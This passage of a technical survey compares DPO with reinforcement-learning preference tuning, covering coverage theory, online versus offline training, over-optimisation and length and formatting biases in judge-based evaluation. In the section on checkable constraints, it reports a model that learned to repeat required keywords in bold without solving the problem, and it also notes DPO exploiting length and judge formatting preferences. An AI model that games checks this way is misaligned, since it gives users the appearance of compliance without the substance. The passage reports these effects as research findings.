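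From this, Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more prone to misspecification than a reward model of the same size, and that this explains why small reward models often work acceptably. The argument is plausible but informal, since they don't measure how much harder the function is for a real network. It also fits Razin and colleagues' earlier finding that an implicit reward model can rank routes almost perfectly while its policy generates none. Ranking needs only the sign of each reward difference, whereas the ideal policy needs the exact differences.

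### A sparse reward and limited data

The difference between the two functions can matter even when both models are expressive enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a model writes two tokens and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Only *k* of the *d* features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model can take advantage of this sparsity with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. DPO cannot, because the ideal weights for its policy are dense. The value of the first token also includes the expected reward of the second, which in this task depends on many features of the first token.

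From *n* preference pairs, the mean squared error in the reward differences is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}} \quad \text{for the reward model, and at least of order} \quad \frac{d}{n} \quad \text{for DPO.}$$

With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, and 100,000 pairs, the bounds are 0.03 for the reward model and 0.1 for DPO, ignoring constants. The DPO bound falls faster as data accumulate, however, and the two cross at about 1.1 million pairs, beyond which the theorem no longer shows an advantage for the reward model. The corresponding bounds for the quality of the final policy cross at about 48,000 pairs.

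The construction is also quite specialized. It fixes the second token's weights at their true values, uses the same token twice in every training response, and adds a sparsity penalty that ordinary reward models don't have. It proves that DPO can need more data than reward learning at equal capacity, but it is weak evidence that real rewards have this structure.

### Experiments with restricted models

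Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing classifier of harmless text as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. They compared RLHF with online DPO and repeated each run with three random seeds.

RLHF did better when the policy was restricted and the reward model was the true reward. Online DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted. It also did better when both were restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to an especially weak reward model. The results match the theory, but the strong reward model needed no training, while the weak one had to learn from preference data. The weak model's errors may therefore come from limited data as well as limited capacity. In another test, Shi and colleagues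 trained explicit and implicit reward models on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and the explicit models' performance declined less as the number of pairs fell.

They also cite larger experiments by others, which support the restricted-policy case better than the restricted-reward case. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment to a weak reward model, and count it as evidence for the restricted-reward case. But PPO also lost when it had the true reward, so the reward model can't be the whole explanation.

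DPO has its clearest advantage when the policy can express the ideal behaviour but the reward model cannot express the true reward. This may be common, because developers rarely use a reward model larger than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. However, a smaller reward model may still be closer to its target if the reward is easier to learn than the policy. Neither Shi and colleagues nor Gopalan and colleagues measure which model is further from its target in a current large system.

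## Which responses preference training can reach

Misspecification can spoil preference tuning even with unlimited data. A more basic limit is that a real training set contains only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write, and the model almost never writes some of the best ones. Preference training can teach a model that a response is good only if that response is labeled in the training data or resembles others that are.

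### Coverage of a dataset and of a model

Coverage is how much probability a source of responses assigns to the responses we want from the trained policy. The source can be whatever wrote the responses in the training pairs, or the model that training starts from, and their coverage can differ greatly. A pool of models that included GPT-4 wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so the dataset may contain excellent answers that a small model would almost never write. Conversely, a model may solve a problem in one attempt out of ten even though the dataset contains no correct solution to it.

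For a dataset, the usual measure compares a policy π with the distribution μ that the responses came from. The data cover the policy with constant *C* if

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt and response.}$$

If *C* is 2, no response is more than twice as common in the policy's output as in the source of the data.

For a model, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use the average number of attempts that the model needs to produce a best response:

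$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where 𝒴\*<sub>x</sub> is the set of responses with the highest reward for the prompt. Lower values are better. A model that solves one problem half the time and another once in 1,000 attempts has a value of 501, although its average success rate is 25%, because the hardest prompts dominate the average.

### How far reweighting can lift a rare response

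Suppose correct responses have a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference model writes a correct response with probability *p*. The ideal policy, which multiplies reference probabilities by exp(reward/beta) and rescales, then does so with probability

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

At a beta of 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000.

| Reference model is correct | Ideal policy, beta 0.1 | Ideal policy, beta 0.05 |
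|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 time in 10,000 | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 1 time in 1 million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 time in 100 million | 0.02% | 83% |

Beta doesn't set a firm limit, since halving it squares the multiplier. But a smaller beta also magnifies errors. If a reward model gives a wrong answer a reward of 1, that answer gets the same multiplier as a correct one.

The calculation also assumes that the reward of every response is known. If the reference model is correct once in 100 million attempts, a training run that samples from it has to generate about 100 million responses before it has a correct one to reinforce. A dataset can supply a correct response from a stronger model, but the policy then has to learn to write a response to which it assigns extremely low probability, and the pairwise loss can fall even if it doesn't learn to do so. The formula also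 leaves out the effect of shared parameters. A network that learns from problems it sometimes solves may get better at problems it never solved, so it could exceed the figures in the table.

In their survey of training methods, Zhao and colleagues distinguish between methods that make useful behaviour reachable and methods that improve behaviour the model can already reach. They usually place offline preference optimisation in the second group.

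### Why offline training needs broader data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that offline pairwise methods need more coverage than reinforcement learning does. They assume that the reference model generated the responses in the dataset, so the responses follow that model's distribution.

Their guarantee for DPO requires global coverage, in which the constant *C* holds for every possible policy. One such policy always writes the reference model's least likely response, so *C* must be at least one divided by that response's probability. *C* is finite because a language model gives every response some probability, but a 200-token response in which each token has probability one half already pushes *C* above 10⁶⁰. The guarantee bounds DPO's shortfall by a multiple of *C*√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses like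 those in the data, so a *C* this large makes the bound useless.

A small example shows how DPO can fail without global coverage. The reference model produces responses A and B half the time each and never produces C. The best policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%. A policy that produces A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50% has the same 4-to-1 odds of A against B, so it has the same DPO loss on any number of pairs of A and B. The loss does not penalise the probability that moved to C, because C is in no pair.

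Song and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the implicit rewards are almost correct in absolute terms, not just relative to each other. If the policy gives A a probability of 79.2%, B 19.8%, and a response that the reference model never writes 1%, the log-ratios of A and B change by only 0.01. But the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model is infinite, and so is its loss under the RLHF objective. They prove a similar result for IPO.

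Reinforcement learning avoids this because it computes the penalty on the policy's own samples. If the policy starts to write C, C appears in the samples and the penalty rises. The optimal policy does at least as well as the reference model, so if all learned rewards lie between −*R* and *R*, its divergence from the reference model is at most 2*R*/β. The data need to cover only policies within that distance.

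This coverage requirement is weaker but can still be hard to meet. A policy that writes a response 10% of the time, when the reference model writes it once in 10 billion, has a divergence of only about 2. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the bound allows a divergence of up to 20. Song and colleagues have to assume that the coverage constant within this divergence is reasonably small.

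The comparison also assumes that rewards are bounded for reinforcement learning but not for DPO. If a reward model gave C an unlimited score, reinforcement learning would fail too. The assumption is realistic, since developers commonly clip or normalise rewards and DPO's implicit reward has no comparable limit. The infinite divergence is less realistic, because it requires a reference probability of exactly zero. In a real model the damage would be finite, and training might never reach the bad policy whose existence the theorem proves.

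### When moving to unseen responses helps

A developer may also want training to move probability to unseen responses. Suppose three responses start out equally likely and contain one, two and three useful facts. Their rewards equal the number of facts, beta is 1, and the data compare only the first two. If the policy has a single parameter, which controls how much more likely a response becomes with each added fact, DPO learns its correct value from those comparisons and changes the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The best response becomes more likely even though it is not in the data, and the other two become less likely. If each response had its own parameter instead, DPO would end at 19%, 51% and 31%, making the best response slightly less likely than at the start.

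Song and colleagues found the same contrast in synthetic experiments. They trained on 10,000 pairs drawn from 50 of 100 possible responses and left the best response out of the data. When the responses shared 16 features, both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response while lowering that of the preferred responses in the data. In a second experiment with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses whether they were good or bad. Lowering the probability of preferred responses, known as likelihood displacement, can help when the model's features let it generalize the preference to better responses.

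### A hybrid of DPO and online sampling

Song and colleagues then tested whether controlling the divergence would improve DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a penalty on divergence from the reference model. It uses responses generated by the current policy to estimate this divergence. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model.

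On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 50.5% and 44.4%. HyPO also gave a lower divergence than DPO, at 27 compared with 45 for the smaller model and 49 compared with 69 for the larger. The smaller model's gain in win rate is less certain, because the standard deviation over three seeds was about 2.5 points for both methods. Training the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

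HyPO still did worse than PPO at summarisation. Song and colleagues suggest that coverage and the penalty may therefore not explain all of reinforcement learning's advantage, and that an explicit reward model may generalise better.

### Offline, semi-online and online training compared

Offline DPO trains on one fixed set of pairs, iterative DPO replaces the pairs after each round of training, and fully online DPO uses fresh responses at every update. Training on pairs generated by the starting model is still offline, because the pairs become off-policy as the policy changes.

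Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that generates the training responses is updated. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and, every *s* training steps, copied the policy's current weights to the generating model. Training is fully online at *s* = 1, while offline training never updates the generating model. They also ran group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

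One set of runs trained on mathematics problems. A program checked each final answer, and DPO paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The other set trained on real users' requests. A ready-made reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
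| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

The Math500 column comes from the mathematics runs, and the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard columns come from the runs on users' requests. A version of GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval responses, and GPT-4o judged the Arena-Hard responses.

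Refreshing the responses mattered more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO did better on AlpacaEval, GRPO did better on Arena-Hard, and the gap between them on mathematics was within the noise. The responses did not have to be completely fresh. DPO with an update every 100 steps scored 58.9% on Math500, as good as online DPO. On users' requests, updating every 100 steps was too unstable with the settings used, perhaps because 32 steps already covered all 1,000 prompts.

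The comparison is unusually clean because the offline runs also used responses from the starting model and labels from the same scorer. However, it covers only one starting model and doesn't test offline data from a stronger model. Responses also grew longer in the online runs trained on users' requests, because the reward model tends to score longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward.

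### Why online training does better

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the argument that RLHF should have no advantage over training directly on preference pairs, because a reward model can't contain more information about preferences than the pairs it learned from, and sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that the two methods have the same solutions, regardless of coverage or the number of pairs, if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the optimisation is exact. This theorem doesn't include a reference model. A second version, which covers DPO, requires the network to be able to express the ideal policy.

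The result is compatible with that of Song and colleagues, who limit the size of explicit rewards but not implicit ones, so the sets of reward functions available to their two methods differ.

Because online methods do win in practice, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. To find out which, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training so that a difference between optimisers could not explain the results. They consider several explanations:

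- *Better control of the penalty.* Online training measures the divergence where the policy actually writes. Swamy and colleagues find evidence that this can't be the whole story, which fits HyPO's partial success.
- *Easier optimisation.* Samples from the current policy might make a good policy easier to find. They find evidence against this as the sole cause too. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that any such benefit doesn't require samples from the very latest policy.
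- *More usable data.* A reward model might be able to learn from a wider range of responses than a policy can. Again, their evidence suggests that this is not enough.
- *A gap between generation and verification.* Checking a response is often simpler than writing one, so the pairs may be enough to learn a good reward but not a good policy.

Swamy and colleagues favour the last explanation, though they claim only that they found less evidence against it than against the others. In the sourdough example, a reward model only has to count words to check an answer against the 40-word limit, whereas a policy has to plan an answer that fits. Once a reward model has learned this simple rule, reinforcement learning searches for a policy that is optimal under it. DPO chooses among all the policies the network can express, including many that fit the pairs but are not optimal under any simple rule.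 The sparse-reward theorem of Shi and colleagues describes a formal case of this.

Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment can't settle whether the generation-verification gap explains online training's advantage, because its labels did not come from a fixed set of preference pairs. The answer checker and the ready-made reward model both supplied new information about each new response, so the argument that sampling adds no information does not apply. A simpler explanation in that setting is that online training gets labels for the mistakes the current policy makes. The generation-verification gap matters most when the reward model and DPO must learn from the same pairs.

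### How training can lose coverage

Online training can still fail if the policy stops producing the best responses. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse. Their theory concerns reinforcement learning rather than offline DPO, and begins with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which PPO and GRPO derive. If every response has its own score θ and a softmax turns scores into probabilities, one exact step of size α changes each score by

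$$\Delta\theta_y = \alpha\, \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where *r̄* is the policy's current average reward. The change is proportional to the response's own probability, so the score of a common, fairly good response can rise much faster than that of a rare, excellent one.

Suppose 5% of the base model's responses are excellent and have a reward of 1, 60% are good and have a reward of 0.9, and 35% are bad and have a reward of 0. The table shows the results after ten steps with α = 1. Its last two rows are for a different method, which the next part explains.

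| | Excellent | Good | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 60.0% | 35.0% | 0.59 |
| REINFORCE, 10 steps | 3.0% | 90.9% | 6.1% | 0.85 |
| Reference resets, 1 round | 6.9% | 75.2% | 17.8% | 0.75 |
| Reference resets, 47 rounds | 90.2% | 9.8% | under 0.1% | 0.99 |

The average reward rises at every step of REINFORCE, but the number of attempts needed to see the excellent response grows from 20 to 34. Further progress is slow because the excellent response is now rarer and the good one is almost as rewarding.

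The loss of coverage can be far worse. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best response, so drawing a few responses and keeping the best would have found it. Before REINFORCE gets within ε of the maximum reward, it passes through policies that need a number of attempts exponential in 1/√ε, and the number of training steps grows at least as fast. The gradients are exact and the responses share no parameters, so neither noise nor interference between responses causes the loss of coverage.

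A penalty towards the base model does not prevent the excellent response from becoming less likely. The penalty has to be weak to allow a near-optimal policy. In the example, the optimal policy writes the excellent response 90% of the time only if beta, the penalty's weight, is about 0.02. At that value, a fall in the response's probability from 5% to 3% changes its penalty term by the equivalent of only 0.01 of reward. The penalty becomes strong only after the response has become extremely rare.

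### Resetting the reference model

The remedy that Huang and colleagues analyse is to move the reference. Training proceeds in rounds, and at the start of each round the current policy becomes the new reference model. A strong penalty keeps each round's target close to this reference, which makes it easier to reach. If each round reaches its target exactly, the policy after *T* rounds is

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{T\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

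so 47 rounds at a beta of 1 have the same result as one perfect round at a beta of 0.02. The best response gets the largest multiplier in every round and never loses probability, as the table shows.

Real training rounds only approximate their targets. Huang and colleagues prove that if each round's divergence from its target is small enough, then for most prompts every policy along the way writes a best response at least half as often as the base model does. For 47 rounds and a coverage value of 20, the divergence can be at most about 7 × 10⁻⁸. They show that, for policies that compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features, a simplified PPO with resets can still meet this strict limit in a number of steps that grows only as 1/ε³.

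The result also extends to a pairwise objective, an online variant of Rebel. Its loss resembles IPO's, but it trains the log-ratio difference to match the difference between the two responses' known rewards, and the current reference model generates both responses. This objective is the part of the theory closest to online DPO, which uses only the preference label and a logistic loss.

Some developers already reset the reference model, and Huang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's training procedures as an example. Lanchantin and colleagues report a related problem in online DPO on mathematics, where response lengths could collapse if the reference model stayed fixed, and validation reward fell with them. This supports the theory only loosely, because they did not measure coverage and the policy's next-token distribution narrowed sharply in all their online and semi-online mathematics runs.

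Resets also weaken the penalty's protection against errors in the reward model, which the theory assumes has none. With enough rounds, the policy can move arbitrarily far towards a response that the reward model scores too highly.

### Over-optimisation when nobody knows the data's source

Offline DPO has the same problem with mistaken rewards. Over-optimisation means the training objective keeps improving while the model's responses get worse. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) observed it in all the models they trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. The win rate against the starting model rose for the first few passes over the data and then dropped considerably. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest did not select the best checkpoint.

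Theorists look for methods whose guarantees need only single-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover the good policy one hopes to match. Barla and colleagues measure this coverage for each prompt by summing π(*y*)²/μ(*y*) over the responses. If the data contain three responses with probabilities of 50%, 49.9% and 0.1%, and the good policy always writes the first, the value is 2. If the data had to cover every policy, the relevant value would be the largest for any policy, which is 1,000 for the policy that always writes the third response.

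The lower value is enough for a method that is pessimistic, meaning that it discounts high rewards for responses that are rare in the data. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, including χ²PO and DPO with an added SFT loss, need access to the distribution that produced the responses or to a model close to it. For UltraFeedback that is impossible, because some responses came from proprietary models whose probabilities are not public.

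Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, instead measures uncertainty through disagreement between models. It splits the pairs into *L* parts and trains a small adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To generate text, it applies a correction that makes the *L* models comparable, gives each response the lowest probability any of them assigns to it, and rescales. If three models give one response probabilities of 20%, 25% and 2%, and another 15%, 12% and 14%, the second ends up six times as likely as the first. A response that gained probability by accident in one model is unlikely to have gained it in all of them.

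Sampling from the lowest probability over whole responses takes a lot of computation, so the main experiments take the minimum token by token. The AlpacaEval 2 results compare each method at its best epoch against the starting model. With Llama 3.1 8B, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, χ²PO 70.7%, and DPO with SFT 69.7%. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. PEPO's win rate also levelled off during longer training instead of falling, as long as *L* was large enough. Two or three parts were enough, and using more hurt the 7-billion-parameter models because each adapter then had too little data.

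The proof provides much weaker support than the experiments. It assumes that prompts and responses share no features, and its bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. It also covers only the exact sampling method, not the token-by-token version. Generation is slower than with a single DPO model because every token requires all the adapters.

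Pessimism also limits what PEPO can gain from unseen responses. When the models disagree about a new response, PEPO makes it less likely, even if it is better than anything in the data. Online training could generate that response and have it scored.

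## How much of the measured gain is length, style or better instruction following

In Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs on users' requests, win rates rose sharply and responses grew longer. A judge gives one verdict on a whole answer, so a higher win rate can mean that the answers are more accurate, contain more detail, or just have more headings and bold type, and each of these possibilities needs a different test.

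### Why DPO makes responses longer

Length bias comes partly from the data. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 public preference datasets and found that chosen responses are generally longer than rejected ones. The plain DPO loss adds to the bias because it does not divide the implicit reward by length. If training makes every token of a response 2% more likely and beta is 0.1, the implicit reward rises by 0.10 for a 50-token response and by 0.40 for a 200-token response.

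Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO overestimates the reward of long chosen responses, which then contribute too much to the gradient. However, a larger margin also lowers a pair's gradient weight, which works in the opposite direction. To look for the bias, they took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. They report that length biased the implicit rewards, but the two sets may differ in other ways, since a short answer that beats a long one probably has some particular merit.

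Their remedy, SamPO, computes the margin from the same number of randomly sampled tokens in each response. In the worked pair from the derivation of DPO, the chosen response has 40 tokens and a log-ratio of +1, and the rejected one 50 tokens and a log-ratio of −3. Sampling 40 tokens from the rejected response brings its log-ratio to −2.4 on average, which reduces the margin from 0.4 to 0.34. Lu and colleagues report improvements of 5% to 12% over DPO.

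The slight length bias in the data cannot account for how long the outputs become. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets. Chosen responses average 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 38 and 35 in a dataset of Reddit post summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they were longer when beta was smaller.

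Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the training responses, but that length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the reward on the trained policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits an explicit reward model. The lengths of the outputs support this, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. When the policy samples a token, the expected log-ratio is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Longer samples therefore tend to accumulate higher implicit rewards even if training has taught the policy nothing about length.

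Their remedy subtracts α times the number of tokens from the reward in the RLHF objective and repeats the DPO derivation. If *m* is the usual DPO margin, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha(|y_c| - |y_r|)\big)$$

When the chosen response is longer, the added term already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair. With an α of 0.01, the pair's initial gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.475 if the chosen response is ten tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.525 if it is ten tokens shorter.

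The penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing GPT-4's verdicts. Models trained with the penalty and a small beta produced answers as long as those from ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

On dialogue, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of the SFT model's answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily for two passes and ended higher, with answers almost half as long. The early peak may therefore have come mostly from the judge's preference for longer answers.

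### How much of the gain remains at equal length

The preference for longer answers is only partly bias, because longer answers usually contain more information. When Hu and colleagues pasted three copies of a GPT-4 answer together, a GPT-4 judge preferred the single copy. When they asked GPT-4 for more detail, its win rate rose. The judge seems to reward added content more than length itself.

Hu and colleagues' benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each tested response with a GPT-4 answer in the same length band. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts in five bands, from under 200 words to 800–1,000. They used the benchmark to test Tülu 2, a family of open chat models, before and after DPO.

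| Tülu 2 model | Average words | Win rate, usual opponent | Gain | Win rate, opponent of similar length | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% → 9.04% | 3.20 |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% → 13.17% | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% → 17.90% | 6.96 |

Measured in percentage points, 68% of the gain remains for the smallest model, 79% for the middle one and 84% for the largest. These shares are somewhat inflated because, at win rates this low, the same improvement adds more points when the starting rate is higher, and the matched opponents raise the starting rates. On the log-odds scale that the Bradley-Terry model uses, the remaining shares are 53%, 56% and 67%.

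The estimate could also be too low, because the longer opponents are also stronger. GPT-4's answers of under 200 words win 21% of comparisons with its unrestricted answers, while those of 200 to 400 words win 47%. DPO moved many Tülu responses from the first band into the second. If GPT-4's very short answers are worse for reasons other than length, the comparison overstates how much of DPO's gain came from length. The bands are also wide, and opponents in the second average 355 words, well above the DPO models' own averages. More than half of DPO's gain on these 2023 models was probably not due to length, but the exact share is quite uncertain.

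### What length control leaves in

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate instead uses a regression to adjust the judge's verdicts for length. The same GPT-4 answers show how well this works, because one model wrote them all and only the requested length differs.

| Requested length | Win rate against GPT-4's unrestricted answers | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | 20.7% | 43.8% |
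| 200–400 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Length control reduces the spread from 50 points to 18. Some of the remaining spread may reflect real differences in quality, because a very short answer can omit something important and a 900-word one can ramble.

Length control can also remove improvements that people notice. Hu and colleagues used a short prompt to ask GPT-4 for a detailed, relevant and logical response. Without any training, this raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%. Human raters, all technology professionals or researchers, preferred the new answers 66.7% of the time, but the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, which means no gain. Raters preferred deliberately concise answers 10.8% of the time, while the length-controlled win rate for those answers was 35.2%. A length-controlled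 win rate may therefore differ a lot from how often people prefer the actual answers.

Formatting is a separate problem from length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) presents a benchmark with 500 altered examples for each of several biases. One example pairs the correct statement that 0.9 is greater than 0.11 with the false claim that 0.11 is greater, which has a bold heading and the words "After careful calculation". Another bias is a preference for specific figures and technical terms. For every bias except length, the benchmark excludes pairs with large differences in length, so that verbosity does not distort the results. AlpacaEval's length control has no term for any of these other features.

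*Judging the Judges* (2026) compares answers formatted in Markdown, with headings, lists and bold type, to the same kind of content in plain prose. Four of five model judges preferred the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time. The annotators judged only 30 pairs, so their result can't be distinguished from no preference, and the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap matters for preference tuning because model judges now often label the training pairs as well as score the results. A model trained with DPO can learn a judge's preference for formatting from the labels, and a similar judge will then score the added formatting as a gain.

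*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts optimisation pressure onto others, and that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. If longer responses no longer win comparisons, for example, a model might learn to sound more confident instead. Changes in style can also affect substance. The paper cites an experiment in which SFT on warmly worded conversations, without any preference tuning, made five models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

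### Constraints that a program can check

IFEval and IFBench use programs to check constraints such as the number of bullet points, so they can show whether a model follows instructions better without rewarding detail or a pleasant tone. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, reports both scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. General preference tuning with DPO raised IFEval from 72.8 to 81.1 and IFBench from 20.7 to 25.5. AlpacaEval 2 rose much more, from 12.4 to 33.5. DPO therefore improved constraint following in this model, but lowered the constraint scores of Olmo 3 Think.

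Pyatkin and colleagues then asked whether DPO or the reinforcement learning method GRPO is better at teaching constraints directly. They combined ordinary requests with up to five constraints and had five other models answer them. For each prompt, they paired a response that satisfied every constraint with a response that violated at least one, which gave 31,751 pairs for DPO. GRPO used the same prompts and constraint-checking programs, but the model in training wrote its own responses.

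| Training on constraints | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, none | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT model, DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT model, GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO model, none | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| DPO model, more DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO model, GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads on IFEval by about nine points when training starts from the SFT model and ten when it starts from the DPO model. On IFBench, its leads are only 3.4 and 1.3 points. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a score near 28% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. Training the DPO model on constraint pairs slightly lowered its IFEval score.

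The comparison holds the prompts, the checking programs and the starting model constant, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss. DPO learned from one fixed pair of responses per prompt, written by other models, while GRPO repeatedly sampled and scored the current policy's responses. GRPO's reward also counted how many constraints a response satisfied, whereas a DPO label did not distinguish a response that failed one constraint from one that failed five. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, DPO did about as well as GRPO once both trained on fresh responses, so the source of the responses may explain much of GRPO's lead here. An online DPO run with these constraints would test this explanation.

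Sharing prompts with DPO may have limited GRPO's gains. DPO needs at least one fully correct response for each prompt, and the five models produced one for only 6% to 26% of the prompts. Of these successes, 54% were on prompts with a single constraint and 2% on prompts with five. In the paper's main experiments, GRPO was not limited to this filtered set, and it raised the DPO model's IFBench score to 44.6 and its IFEval score to 92.2.

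That model also shows how checkable scores can mislead. Its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, and when GPT-4.1 rated its responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, it scored them lower than those from before the training. One prompt was a mathematics problem about the price of flowers that also required the answer to contain certain keywords and highlighted sections. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem. Adding a general reward model to the checks brought AlpacaEval 2 back up to 31.6 but lowered IFEval to 86.1 and IFBench to 30.

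A gain on IFEval, which uses only 25 constraint templates, can also be quite narrow. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on the same templates but with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used limits of 1 to 20. It did consistently worse than a model trained on the test's own range. Some of what it learned was evidently tied to particular values, which is one more reason to give IFBench greater weight.

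### What carries over to another domain

Another way to test a gain is to see whether it holds on a different kind of text. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. In the main experiment, the models learned from human preferences between summaries of informal Reddit posts, then summarised news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each news summary with one written by a person. The table gives the win rates for Llama.

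| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT and DPO on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT and PPO on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT and GRPO on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| SFT on a stronger model's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| SFT and DPO on a stronger model's news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% |

DPO added 30 points on Reddit posts and 22 on news, so nearly three quarters of its gain carried over. DPO and GRPO score almost the same on news. Karouzos and colleagues stress that the gap between the two domains is far larger for DPO (31.8 points) than for GRPO (3.8), but this is because GRPO barely improved on the Reddit posts it was trained on. These figures are therefore weak evidence that online training transfers better.

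The last two rows use pseudo-labelling. A stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, summarised each news article, and its summary was treated as the chosen response and the original human summary as the rejected one. This gave the best results on news, but SFT alone on the stronger model's summaries did better than SFT followed by DPO. The gain therefore came from the stronger model's writing, and the pairwise comparison added nothing. As a check, Karouzos and colleagues had the stronger model summarise Reddit posts instead. DPO on those pairs scored 62.9% on news, 15.6 points below DPO on news pairs, so most of the benefit came from training on news text.

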